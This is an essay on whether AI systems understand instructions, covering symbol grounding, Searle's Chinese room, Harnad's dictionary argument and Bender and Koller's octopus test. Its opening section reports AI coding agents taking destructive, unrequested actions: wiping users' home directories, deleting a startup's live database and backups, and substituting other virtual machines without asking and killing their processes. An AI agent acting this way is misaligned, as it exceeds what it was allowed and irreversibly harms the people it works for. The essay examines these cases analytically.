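# Do AI systems understand what they are told to do? Meaning, grounding and the following of goals

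## What it would take for a machine to understand an instruction

People now give instructions to artificial intelligence systems in ordinary language. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to act as an assistant. Some systems only give answers, while others are agents, which choose actions in software or the physical world to complete a task. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether any of these systems understands its instructions, and about how much that matters if it completes the task.

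Long before computers existed, Descartes thought that someone might build a machine that uttered words, but that no such machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey of the dispute with that passage, because language models appear to do what Descartes ruled out. Some researchers now credit the models with something close to human linguistic ability, while others see memorised text and shallow pattern matching. They disagree partly because the word "understand" covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

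### One command, five questions

A small company runs a software agent with access to its cloud storage, where nightly copies of the customer database go back two years. An engineer types "delete the old backups". She wants to cut the storage bill, and she takes it for granted that the last month's copies will stay. Whether she gets what she wants depends on five things:

1. Do the words pick out the right things?
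2. Does the system know what its actions will do to those things?
3. Does it work out what the speaker wanted?
4. Does it keep hold of the instruction, and of the true state of things, while it works?
5. Does what it has understood govern what it does?

Suppose the storage also contains a folder called "backups_old" that holds the only scans of the company's contracts. The agent may know what deletion does, understand that the engineer wants to save money and keep recent copies, and stick to its plan throughout. It still deletes the contracts, because it matched the engineer's words to the wrong folder. Users of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 experienced a failure of this sort in 2026. The Decoder reported that the model tried to overwrite the HOME variable, which holds the location of a user's files, for use as a temporary directory, and wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI said there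 were "a handful" of cases and called the error an honest mistake.

An agent can also find the right files and not know how they depend on one another. Many backup systems save only what has changed since the previous night, so if the agent deletes the old copies, the recent ones become useless too. A similar failure happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the firm's test environment. The deletion erased the live database and its backups, because the hosting company kept them on the same volume. The case is imperfect, because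 nobody had asked for a deletion and a model's later account of its conduct is weak evidence of what caused it, but the command clearly affected more than it was supposed to.

The word "old" has no fixed boundary, and an agent that reads it as "older than today" will leave the engineer with a single copy. Every file the agent deletes is an old backup, so it has followed the wording of the instruction but missed its purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, warns that requests as plain as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data.

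On long jobs, an agent can also go wrong because its information has become outdated or incomplete. It might list the files and make a sound plan, then delete a fresh copy that a colleague moved into the folder half an hour later, because it is still relying on the old list. Or the engineer may have typed "keep the last month", but the condition has dropped out of the material that the model is processing. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits that a user had made during the task. The company therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

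Finally, an agent might get all of this right and still delete last month's copies. If asked beforehand, it would have said correctly that the engineer wants them. But if its training rewarded a low storage figure, it may act to lower that figure regardless of what it can say about the engineer's wishes. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended. That result alone does not show whether the model misjudges the user's intention or judges it correctly and goes beyond it anyway, and the two faults need different fixes.

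Real incidents tend to mix the five. The security company NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, describes an agent with permission to delete three named virtual machines. When it could not find those names, without asking, it substituted three other machines, killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project's files. The agent acted on the wrong machines and failed to follow the speaker's wishes, since someone who names three machines does not mean any three. If the model registered at the time that the names did not match, as it seems to have done, it had the information it needed to stop.

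### Ability and experience

All five questions are about what a system can do. "Understand" can also mean having a conscious experience of grasping something, and a system might conceivably pass every test of ability without that experience. John Searle's argument that no program understands anything merely by running gets some of its force from this second sense.

Evidence about deleted files, or about a network's internal workings, bears mostly on the first sense. Public and expert opinion differ on the second, which concerns consciousness. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they find an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of those experts hold that consciousness depends on the metabolism of living things. Others think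 a machine could be conscious but that today's models lack features the leading theories require, such as feedback loops that sustain internal states. An agent's success in deleting the right backups doesn't help settle whether it is conscious. Engineers who say that it "knows" or "guessed" something can mean those words in the first sense only.

Some claims are more modest than saying that a model understands in either sense. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that states inside a language model can be about things in the world, but they do not claim that the model therefore understands language or has a mind. They think such states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough by themselves.

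### From predicting text to acting on it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, given everything that came before. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". Training penalizes the model according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one hundredth. An algorithm then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats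 this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, which lets each token draw information from the others in proportion to their relevance. This allows a model to connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given "delete the old backups", it might well add more items to a to-do list. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example prompts paired with good responses, then adjust it towards the responses that human raters rank highest. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also reward a model for how it behaves over whole tasks, as OpenAI did with its simulated user.

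Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next word. They find two mistakes in it. It leaves out post-training, which shapes the model for ends other than prediction, and it treats the objective that formed a system as a full description of what the system does. They are right that the inference is invalid, but that is not evidence that language models do understand. Researchers have to study a trained model to find out what abilities it has.

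A language model on its own still produces only text. To make an agent, engineers write a program that gives the model the instruction and descriptions of tools, such as one that lists a directory and one that runs a command. The model writes a call to a tool, the program executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next call. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Live Science article on the PocketOS loss, explains that an agent, unlike a chatbot, can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. But the agent's information about the storage consists of file names, sizes, dates and whatever else a tool returned. A fact about tonight's storage cannot guide the next step if it never entered the text or has since dropped out of it.

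Developers also limit the damage from mistakes by restricting what a model can do, though this doesn't change how well it understands the task. OpenAI runs its Codex agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default blocks network access and confines edits to the current project, although users can loosen both limits. The users whose home directories GPT-5.6 wiped had let it run with full access and no sandbox.

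Robots that follow instructions use one of two designs. In the older one, a language model turns a spoken or written request into steps and a separate controller moves the limbs. The newer design trains one network on camera images, language, the robot's joint positions and recordings of movements, so that it can turn commands and images into motion. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 blog post about their paper, name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples of such vision-language-action models. They also ask which part of any composite system of this kind carries the meaning. It might be the base model, a planning module, or the whole loop of model and tools over time. The same question applies to understanding. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the fault may lie in the model or in a tool that returned an incomplete list.

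### Performance and competence

Suppose the company tests its agent fifty times before giving it access to the real storage, and it deletes the right files every time. Those results are its performance, and the underlying ability that the company hopes they reveal is its competence. Cognitive scientists distinguish the two because either can occur without the other. If every file that should go had "old" in its name, the agent could have scored fifty out of fifty by matching that word, and it would then fail in a folder where the files are named only by date. Its training texts could also have included the test itself, or something very like it. Millière and Buckner cite models that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. The study behind that example dates from 2023, several generations of models ago,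 but it is still sound to test a model by changing details that should make no difference and checking whether it still succeeds.

Failure can be just as misleading about whether an agent understood an instruction. An agent that leaves the old backups in place may have identified them correctly but lacked permission to delete them.

For these reasons, a single success or failure proves little. Better evidence comes from tightly controlled experiments with new material and from studying the network's internals. Researchers can use a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity) to read a piece of information, then alter that information to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

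### Five kinds of grounding

Whether the agent's words pick out the right things is a practical form of the symbol grounding problem, an older philosophical puzzle about how symbols inside a machine can be about anything in the world without a human to interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five different relations that writers on the subject call "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
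|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and the perceptions and movements that belong to it within the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What one speaker means and what the other takes them to mean | A listener who asks for an ambiguous remark again in other words |
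| Epistemic | An expression and a store of facts | MYCIN, a 1970s program that checked a patient's symptoms against medical rules on blood infections |

An agent given the engineer's command could have several of these kinds of grounding at once. Its model has learned from text that backups are associated with copies, restores and crashes, which is relational grounding. Looking up the company's data retention rule would give it epistemic grounding, and writing back to ask what counts as old would give it communicative grounding. A model trained only on text has little or no sensorimotor grounding. Referential grounding would be whatever makes its internal state for "backup" a state about backups.

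Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that referential grounding is basic, and they argue by elimination. Sensorimotor grounding ties one representation to another inside the same system, but doesn't explain how the second comes to be about anything. Communicative grounding relies on what the speakers' representations already mean, and epistemic grounding on what the entries in the database already mean. Relational grounding is harder to rule out, because a rich enough web of relations might seem to fix meanings by itself. They reply that indefinitely many webs are internally coherent, and nothing within a web shows which one fits the actual world. For example, an inventory of backups could be perfectly consistent and still describe another company's storage.

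Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts this ranking even though he thinks the grounding problem for language models remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relational grounding a larger role. It argues that people's talk about real things leaves relational traces in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model, and that if a model's states refer to anything, they do so through this process. This view is compatible with the elimination argument, since the traces matter only because people were already referring to things.

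Referential grounding concerns whether the word "backup" refers to backups at all. A model could have it and still pick the wrong folder, as a new employee with perfect English might. Communicative grounding comes closest to working out what the engineer wanted. None of the five kinds of grounding covers an agent that loses the condition about last month halfway through the job, or one that keeps it and deletes the copies anyway.

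## The Chinese room and the dictionary: can symbols mean anything to a program?

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that carried out commands typed in ordinary English. It is now called SHRDLU, after the name he gave its simulated robot. The robot had one hand, which moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table on a display screen, and the program could answer questions about what it had done. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) argued that earlier translation programs had failed because they lacked knowledge of what the words were about. His remedy was to give a program detailed knowledge of one very small subject. He also published how each step worked, so a reader can look for the point where the program connects a word to a thing.

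### Picking up a big red block

The first command in Winograd's sample dialogue is "pick up a big red block". The program begins with the grammar. "Pick" is a verb in its plain form, so the sentence may be a command. The dictionary lists "pick" as a verb that can combine with a particle. The next word is "up", and the dictionary has an entry for "pick up". That entry requires one object, so the program looks for a noun phrase. It finds "a", the adjectives "big" and "red", and the noun "block", and checks that "a" and "block" are both singular.

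Each word's definition is itself a small program, and together they build a description of the object, starting from the noun and working backwards. In simplified notation, the result is a search for some X that meets three conditions:

IS(X, BLOCK) and COLOR(X, RED) and SIZE(X) > SIZE(200 × 200 × 200)

Size here is the sum of an object's three dimensions, and "big" means more than 600 units. The program searches its stored facts about the scene and finds an object, B6, that fits.

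Picking up B6 means grasping it and raising the hand, and the hand can only grasp a block with nothing on top. The stored facts include SUPPORT(B6, B7), meaning that a green block, B7, is on top of B6. The grasping procedure therefore calls another procedure, which finds a free space on the table and plans to put B7 there. This requires grasping B7, so the grasping procedure runs again for B7 before its first run has finished. Once the whole plan works, the program sends the display a series of instructions, of only three kinds (move the hand, grasp, let go), and prints "OK".

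SHRDLU did well on several of the abilities needed to follow instructions. It worked out the consequences of its actions before it moved anything. When a user typed "grasp the pyramid" and the scene contained three, it did nothing and replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. It also recorded its goals, so a user who kept asking "why did you do that?" eventually got the answer "because you asked me to".

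But SHRDLU had no camera. Winograd assumed that the robot had some sort of eye, and he supplied the shape, size, colour and position of every object as data before the conversation began, including the fact COLOR(B6, RED). He pointed out that a new colour would need no programming. Someone could enter the facts that object B11 is MAUVE and that MAUVE is a colour. The program could then handle mauve blocks just as well as red ones, because in both cases it only matches one symbol against another. It handles the word "block" the same way. Winograd fixed what "red" and "block" stood for by writing the dictionary entries and the list of facts to fit each other.

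In the simulation, the list always matched the picture on the screen, because the program drew the picture from the same data. With a real table, the two could differ. If someone repainted B6 green overnight, the list would still have it as red, and a request for a red block could end with the arm holding a green one.

### McDermott's complaint about names

Winograd's symbols are easy to follow because he spelled them like English words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this habit, common in the field, led researchers to fool themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he objected to programmers naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he said the researcher should call his main loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still persuade anyone that it does what the old name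 described. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on reasoning from Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). When McDermott renamed the second symbol G1073, the program's grasp of happiness looked much more doubtful.

The same test works on SHRDLU. Suppose a programmer renames RED as G1 and SUPPORT as G2 everywhere, including in the dictionary entries. The program will pick up the same blocks as before. A patient reader of the code could still learn something about G2, because when G2 holds between two objects, the hand can't grasp the first until it has moved the second. That is at least part of what it means for one thing to rest on another. The reader could learn almost nothing about G1, because being red has no effect on how an object behaves in the toy world. So the reader relies on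 the name more for RED than for SUPPORT. But even the rule for G2 isn't specific to blocks, since it would also fit a file that a computer can't move until another program has released it.

### Searle's room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* argued that no program understands anything merely by running. He directed the argument mainly at Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, but said it also applied to SHRDLU.

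Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass in further Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols that come in are questions and the ones that go out are answers, as good as a native speaker's. His reasoning can be set out in six steps:

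1. The man in the room carries out every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If carrying out that program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. So carrying out that program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. Nothing in the story depends on which program it is, since every program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form.
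6. So no program is enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle thought that some machines can understand. He regarded the brain as one, and he allowed that an artificial device might be another if it had the same relevant causal powers. But he thought that simulating understanding on a computer doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is to the third step. On this view, the man is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know which Chinese symbol means "hamburger".

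Defenders of the systems reply can still say that the memorised program produces a second mind, which understands Chinese although the man whose brain runs it does not. Searle found that absurd, but the scenario is so far from anything people have experienced that a sense of absurdity is poor evidence. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token, so a man who did one per second would need over 3,000 years to produce a single token. The systems reply shows that the system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But it gives no positive reason to believe that the system does understand, so Searle's conclusion might still be true.

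Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot that sees, walks and handles things. Searle first observed that this gives up the view he was attacking, because it adds causal contact with the world to the program. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from a camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in the same journal issue that this shows only that an odd causal connection, with a man in the middle, is the wrong kind, and that some other connection between a robot's symbols and the world might work. Searle's answer also depends again on what the man knows, so it is no stronger than his answer to the systems reply.

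Searle's 1980 argument is stated in terms of intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something, and none of its steps mentions consciousness. But the second step is supported by the man's ability to tell that he understands English and doesn't understand Chinese, which is evidence about his conscious experience. Searle made the link explicit in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he argued that a state can only really be about something if it is conscious or could become so. Anyone who accepts that will deny understanding to a system that can't be conscious, however well it performs. Someone who uses "understand" to mean an ability has little reason to agree, because Searle stipulates that the room can converse.

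### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would look up a word, find a string of other symbols, look those up, and find more. If they already spoke a language, they might eventually decipher the symbols, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, by using what they know about languages and the world. But someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from, and would keep looking up symbols forever without learning what any of them meant.

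Winograd had described this circle himself, and it did not trouble him. He thought people define a concept like justice through examples and experiences, and that its meaning depends on everything else the speaker knows. In his view, two speakers can communicate because their models of the world are similar. That may well be true of people, who have had the experiences, but SHRDLU had only the symbols and the relations between them.

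Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols isn't enough to give them meaning, but his argument doesn't depend on what a man in a room reports, and it allows for a solution. Searle's man can carry out any computation by following its rules, but he can't do the work of a light sensor that way. If he looks at the object himself, he sees what the symbol is about. Harnad concluded that Searle's argument doesn't apply to a system with the right sensory equipment, though he left open whether such a system would consciously experience meaning.

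In Harnad's proposal, which builds up from the senses, the system first forms internal copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it judge how alike two things are. It then learns by trial and error to pick out the features that separate one category from another, such as horses from other animals. The names of these learned categories are its basic symbols, and it can define further words from them. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra they meet.

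A robot built this way would have learned to tell red things from green ones, so it would notice that someone had repainted the block. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding still applies, because something has to make the stored sensory pattern about red things. Harnad's insistence on correction partly answers this objection. A learner that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one gets sick, so whether the mushroom is poisonous affects which patterns the learner keeps.

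### What Harnad says about language models

Harnad has not changed his mind about grounding, even though language models hold conversations that his dictionary learner never could. His *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. To pass the verbal version, T2, a machine must converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. To pass T3, it must also deal with the things the words refer to as well as a person does. Harnad classes language models as T2 systems and says that they pass T2 by cheating, because they find patterns in a vast store of text written by people whose own words were grounded. He compares this text to crib notes in an exam.

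Harnad also points to research on the structure of dictionaries, which suggests that a person who has directly learned the right set of content words, perhaps as few as 1,000, could in principle learn all the rest from definitions. Children learn many of these words early. In Harnad's view, a language model has learned none of them directly, because it has never sorted things by acting on them and finding out whether it was right. He doesn't think a camera alone would be enough, because he regards action as the critical part.

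A learner who already understands the basic words can learn new ones from a language model's definitions, even if the model, like a printed dictionary, isn't grounded. So Harnad doesn't claim that the models' answers are useless or usually wrong.

### Solving the problem or going around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a similar verdict by a more formal route. They compare two ways in which a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. The person can consult texts and interpret them, or can prompt a language model and interpret its output. Write *h* for the person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. The language model's answer is sound if

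P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

The left side is the set of claims that the person reads off the model's output. The right side is the set that an ideally capable person could draw from reliable texts, and any claim in the output that falls outside this set is a hallucination. In their example, Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. An answer that lists only light and carbon dioxide is sound but incomplete.

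In this framework, people also have a direct connection to the world through experience, which a language model lacks. The model works on text whose meaning people have already supplied. Floridi and colleagues therefore say that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding but rejects "circumvent", because he thinks there is only one way to get grounding and the models haven't taken it. He also thinks Floridi and colleagues define experience too narrowly, since their definition covers receiving input from things but not doing anything with them. For an operator, the disagreement is mostly about what to call the same situation.

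### Do these arguments predict any failures?

If Searle's argument is right, a system that lacks understanding need not behave any differently from one that has it. He stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and a robot with the room inside it could pick up a red block whenever someone asked. If Searle is right that such a robot understands nothing, its owner could not learn this from its work.

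Harnad's view has more practical consequences, though not for conversation, where he accepts that cheating can succeed. It matters in cases like the repainted block, where a system that takes its facts from an outdated list will go wrong but one that can detect the colour itself will not. However, a camera and a small program that classifies colours would also prevent this error, and Harnad would hardly call that full grounding. His standard is the ability to do everything a normal person can do with the things they talk about, which is far more than most instructions require. Present-day robots, which train on camera images and recorded movements, offer a better test of how much direct contact with objects adds. In their octopus thought experiment, Bender and Koller give a specific request that a system trained on text alone should fail.

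Software agents are an awkward case for Harnad. An agent told to delete old backups has no body, but it can list, open and delete the files it has to deal with. If its post-training rewarded it for handling the right files, it has learned by acting and being corrected, at least in this narrow domain. GPT-5.6 nevertheless wiped users' home directories, which are the sort of thing it could inspect and act on. Experienced human administrators have also deleted the wrong directory, and nobody blames that on a lack of sensorimotor grounding.

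Floridi and colleagues list real sources of error in language models, including the conversion of text into tokens, gaps in the training data, ambiguous prompts and randomness in word choice. But their definition of a hallucination does not depend on the model's lack of a link to experience. A robot with excellent senses could still receive an ambiguous request or make a random error.

Their standard also applies to claims, not actions. A model that refuses to answer counts as perfectly sound because it makes no claims, but an agent that refuses every command is useless. Their treatment of ambiguity helps more. They say that when several situations could have produced the same prompt, the safe answer contains only the claims that hold in all of them. For the engineer's backups, this would mean deleting the copies that are old on every reasonable reading and asking her about the others. An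 agent doesn't need grounded symbols to follow such a rule. SHRDLU did something close to it when it left all three pyramids where they were.

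## The octopus test: can meaning be learned from text alone?

Harnad's dictionary learner looks up one word at a time, which is not how language models learn. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem for systems that learn from large amounts of running text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

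### Two islands and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph that an earlier visitor left, and they start messaging each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, posing as B.

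Small talk goes well because a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult. But B used to answer similar-looking messages with encouragement, so the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that, but only because she reads a meaning into it.

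Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that it would give itself away at this point if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed.

They also gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the prompt as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, he recommended placing the sticks over one's head in one continuation.

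### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what speakers use them for:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in M matches an expression with an intent a speaker can use it to convey, and understanding *e* means working out *i*. For the engineer in the earlier example, *e* is "delete the old backups" and *i* is her wish to cut the storage bill without losing recent copies. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it. A listener combines that meaning with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. Intents can be about abstract things, such as a bank account, a computer's file system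 or a hypothetical world.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A language model's training data contains only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which two smaller thought experiments support. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees a program run, and is then asked to execute one. In the other, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but they think the unfairness shows what the training data lacks.

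They also concede that in the Java case a learner could pick up some of what programs do, because real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They class this as partial grounding, and say that the learner's developer would have to equip it to recognise a unit test. But ordinary prose contains a lot of similar material. A novel may describe a master's order, what the servant did, and the master's complaint that he had meant something else. If text holds many traces of what speakers wanted and what happened next, the data is less one-sided than the third step requires. We would then need experiments to find out how much a learner can recover from such traces.

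### How the prediction has fared

The octopus story combines a claim of principle, that a system trained only on form doesn't learn meaning, with a prediction that a sensitive enough test will reveal this. The claim could be true even if the prediction is false. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders might never notice the switch, and the question is whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then, which no conversation could settle.

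Many researchers have mistaken Bender and Koller's claim for a measurement of how particular models perform. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises papers that cite it this way. One such paper used the claim to motivate a new way of adjusting a model's training, although the adjusted model would still have learned from form alone.

The prediction has not held up well. In 2019 GPT-2 continued "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By 2022 models trained to predict text were solving much harder quantitative problems. Millière and Buckner report that leading models now match or exceed people on benchmarks of graduate-level science, and reliably pass short controlled Turing tests. A current assistant will also give sensible advice about the bear, but this no longer proves much, since the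 paper and later discussion of it are probably in the training text. This is less of a problem for tasks that resemble invented languages. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests GPT-4o and two other models on such tasks, and argues from the results that the models generalise by way of meaning.

These successes don't refute the claim that meaning can't, in principle, be learned from form alone. Post-training and training on images both take today's assistants beyond form, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempted such systems. But they wrongly expected pure language models to fail at simple sums.

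I think the octopus fails because nobody has told it anything about bears or weapons, which is a more ordinary reason than Bender and Koller suggest. It has only overheard two people chatting about their daily lives. B can't see A's bear either, but he could help because he knows what bears and sticks are like, and people have written down a great deal of what he knows. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of form makes no difference, because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But more small talk wouldn't teach it what an encyclopedia would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the imitation as breaking down when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus can't observe, but that would be a problem for B too.

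### Words without things

A different reply is that the octopus already has part of what meaning consists of. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people understand many words and phrases that refer to nothing. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent. The phrases "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine" make sense, although nobody has made the first and nobody could make the second. People can also reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio, a former army base with fine views.

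Physical things can work the same way. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be too small to see, or exist only online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference through its relations to other concepts. Text reveals these roles because people use their concepts when they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

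Their examples count against the view that meaning is just reference. But Bender and Koller define meaning through speakers' intents, which can be about hypothetical worlds, so the king of San Francisco fits their definition well enough. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, approaches the same issue through the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the thing a word refers to from the word's sense, the way it presents that thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. Whether a language model grasps meaning then depends partly on whether we take meaning to be sense or reference.

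Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Treating reference as optional may be fine for a concept like "justice". It is less reassuring for an agent with permission to delete things, because the agent has to connect an instruction about backups to particular files.

The theory also has older problems, including holism. If a concept's meaning depends on its place in the whole network, any change to the network could change every meaning in it. Two people with slightly different beliefs about the post would then never mean the same thing by "stamp", and what an agent means by "backup" would change with every update. Defenders can reply that roles only need to be similar, or that only some links define a concept.

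The second answer requires a way to tell defining links from ordinary facts. An unsigned blog post, *Language Models and Meaning*, argues that word statistics can't provide one, since "a scalpel is a surgical instrument" and "a scalpel is sharp" are both just likely strings. I don't find this persuasive. People write about blunt scalpels but hardly ever about scalpels that aren't instruments, so the difference between the two sentences does show up in text. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a firm line between definitions and facts.

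A harder question is whether a correlation amounts to an inference. Someone who accepts that all the copies are over a month old and that this file is one of the copies, but denies that the file is over a month old, has made a mistake. The fact that two words often occur together doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion in this way. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether the correlations a model learns are inferential roles or only simulate them. They add that Ned Block, a leading developer of the theory, required the roles to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and was unsure whether a conceptual role is itself a meaning or only helps to determine one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also holds that even a theory based on inference requires some interaction with the world, for example to connect the sight of a cat with the words "this is a cat". A language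 model by itself has little such interaction, though an agent that reads a directory and then deletes a file has rather more.

### What text teaches about colours and directions

If text reveals conceptual roles, a model trained only on text should still represent similar colours as similar. Abdou, Kulmizev, Hershcovich and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, using data from 51 speakers of American English who had named 330 colour chips. They placed the chips in a colour space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. They then checked whether these distances agreed with the distances between the vectors, or lists of numbers, that text-trained models such as BERT use for 18 one-word colour terms. For example, if "orange" is closer to "red" than to "blue" in the colour space, it should also be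 closer in the model.

They found a statistically significant correspondence, which was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. Eighteen terms give only 153 pairs to compare, and a statistically significant correspondence can still be weak. But from text alone, BERT had learned something about how colours look.

Later studies complicate this result. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) found that the match holds for plain colour words but weakens for subjective and abstract descriptions. Learning the colours of particular objects from text is a separate problem, because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual and are more likely to remark on a green banana than a yellow one. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) studied how this reporting bias distorts what text-trained models learn about the colours of objects. A follow-up, *Do ever larger octopi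 still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), found that larger models such as GPT-3 came much closer to people's judgments, so the distortion seems to be partly a weakness of small models.

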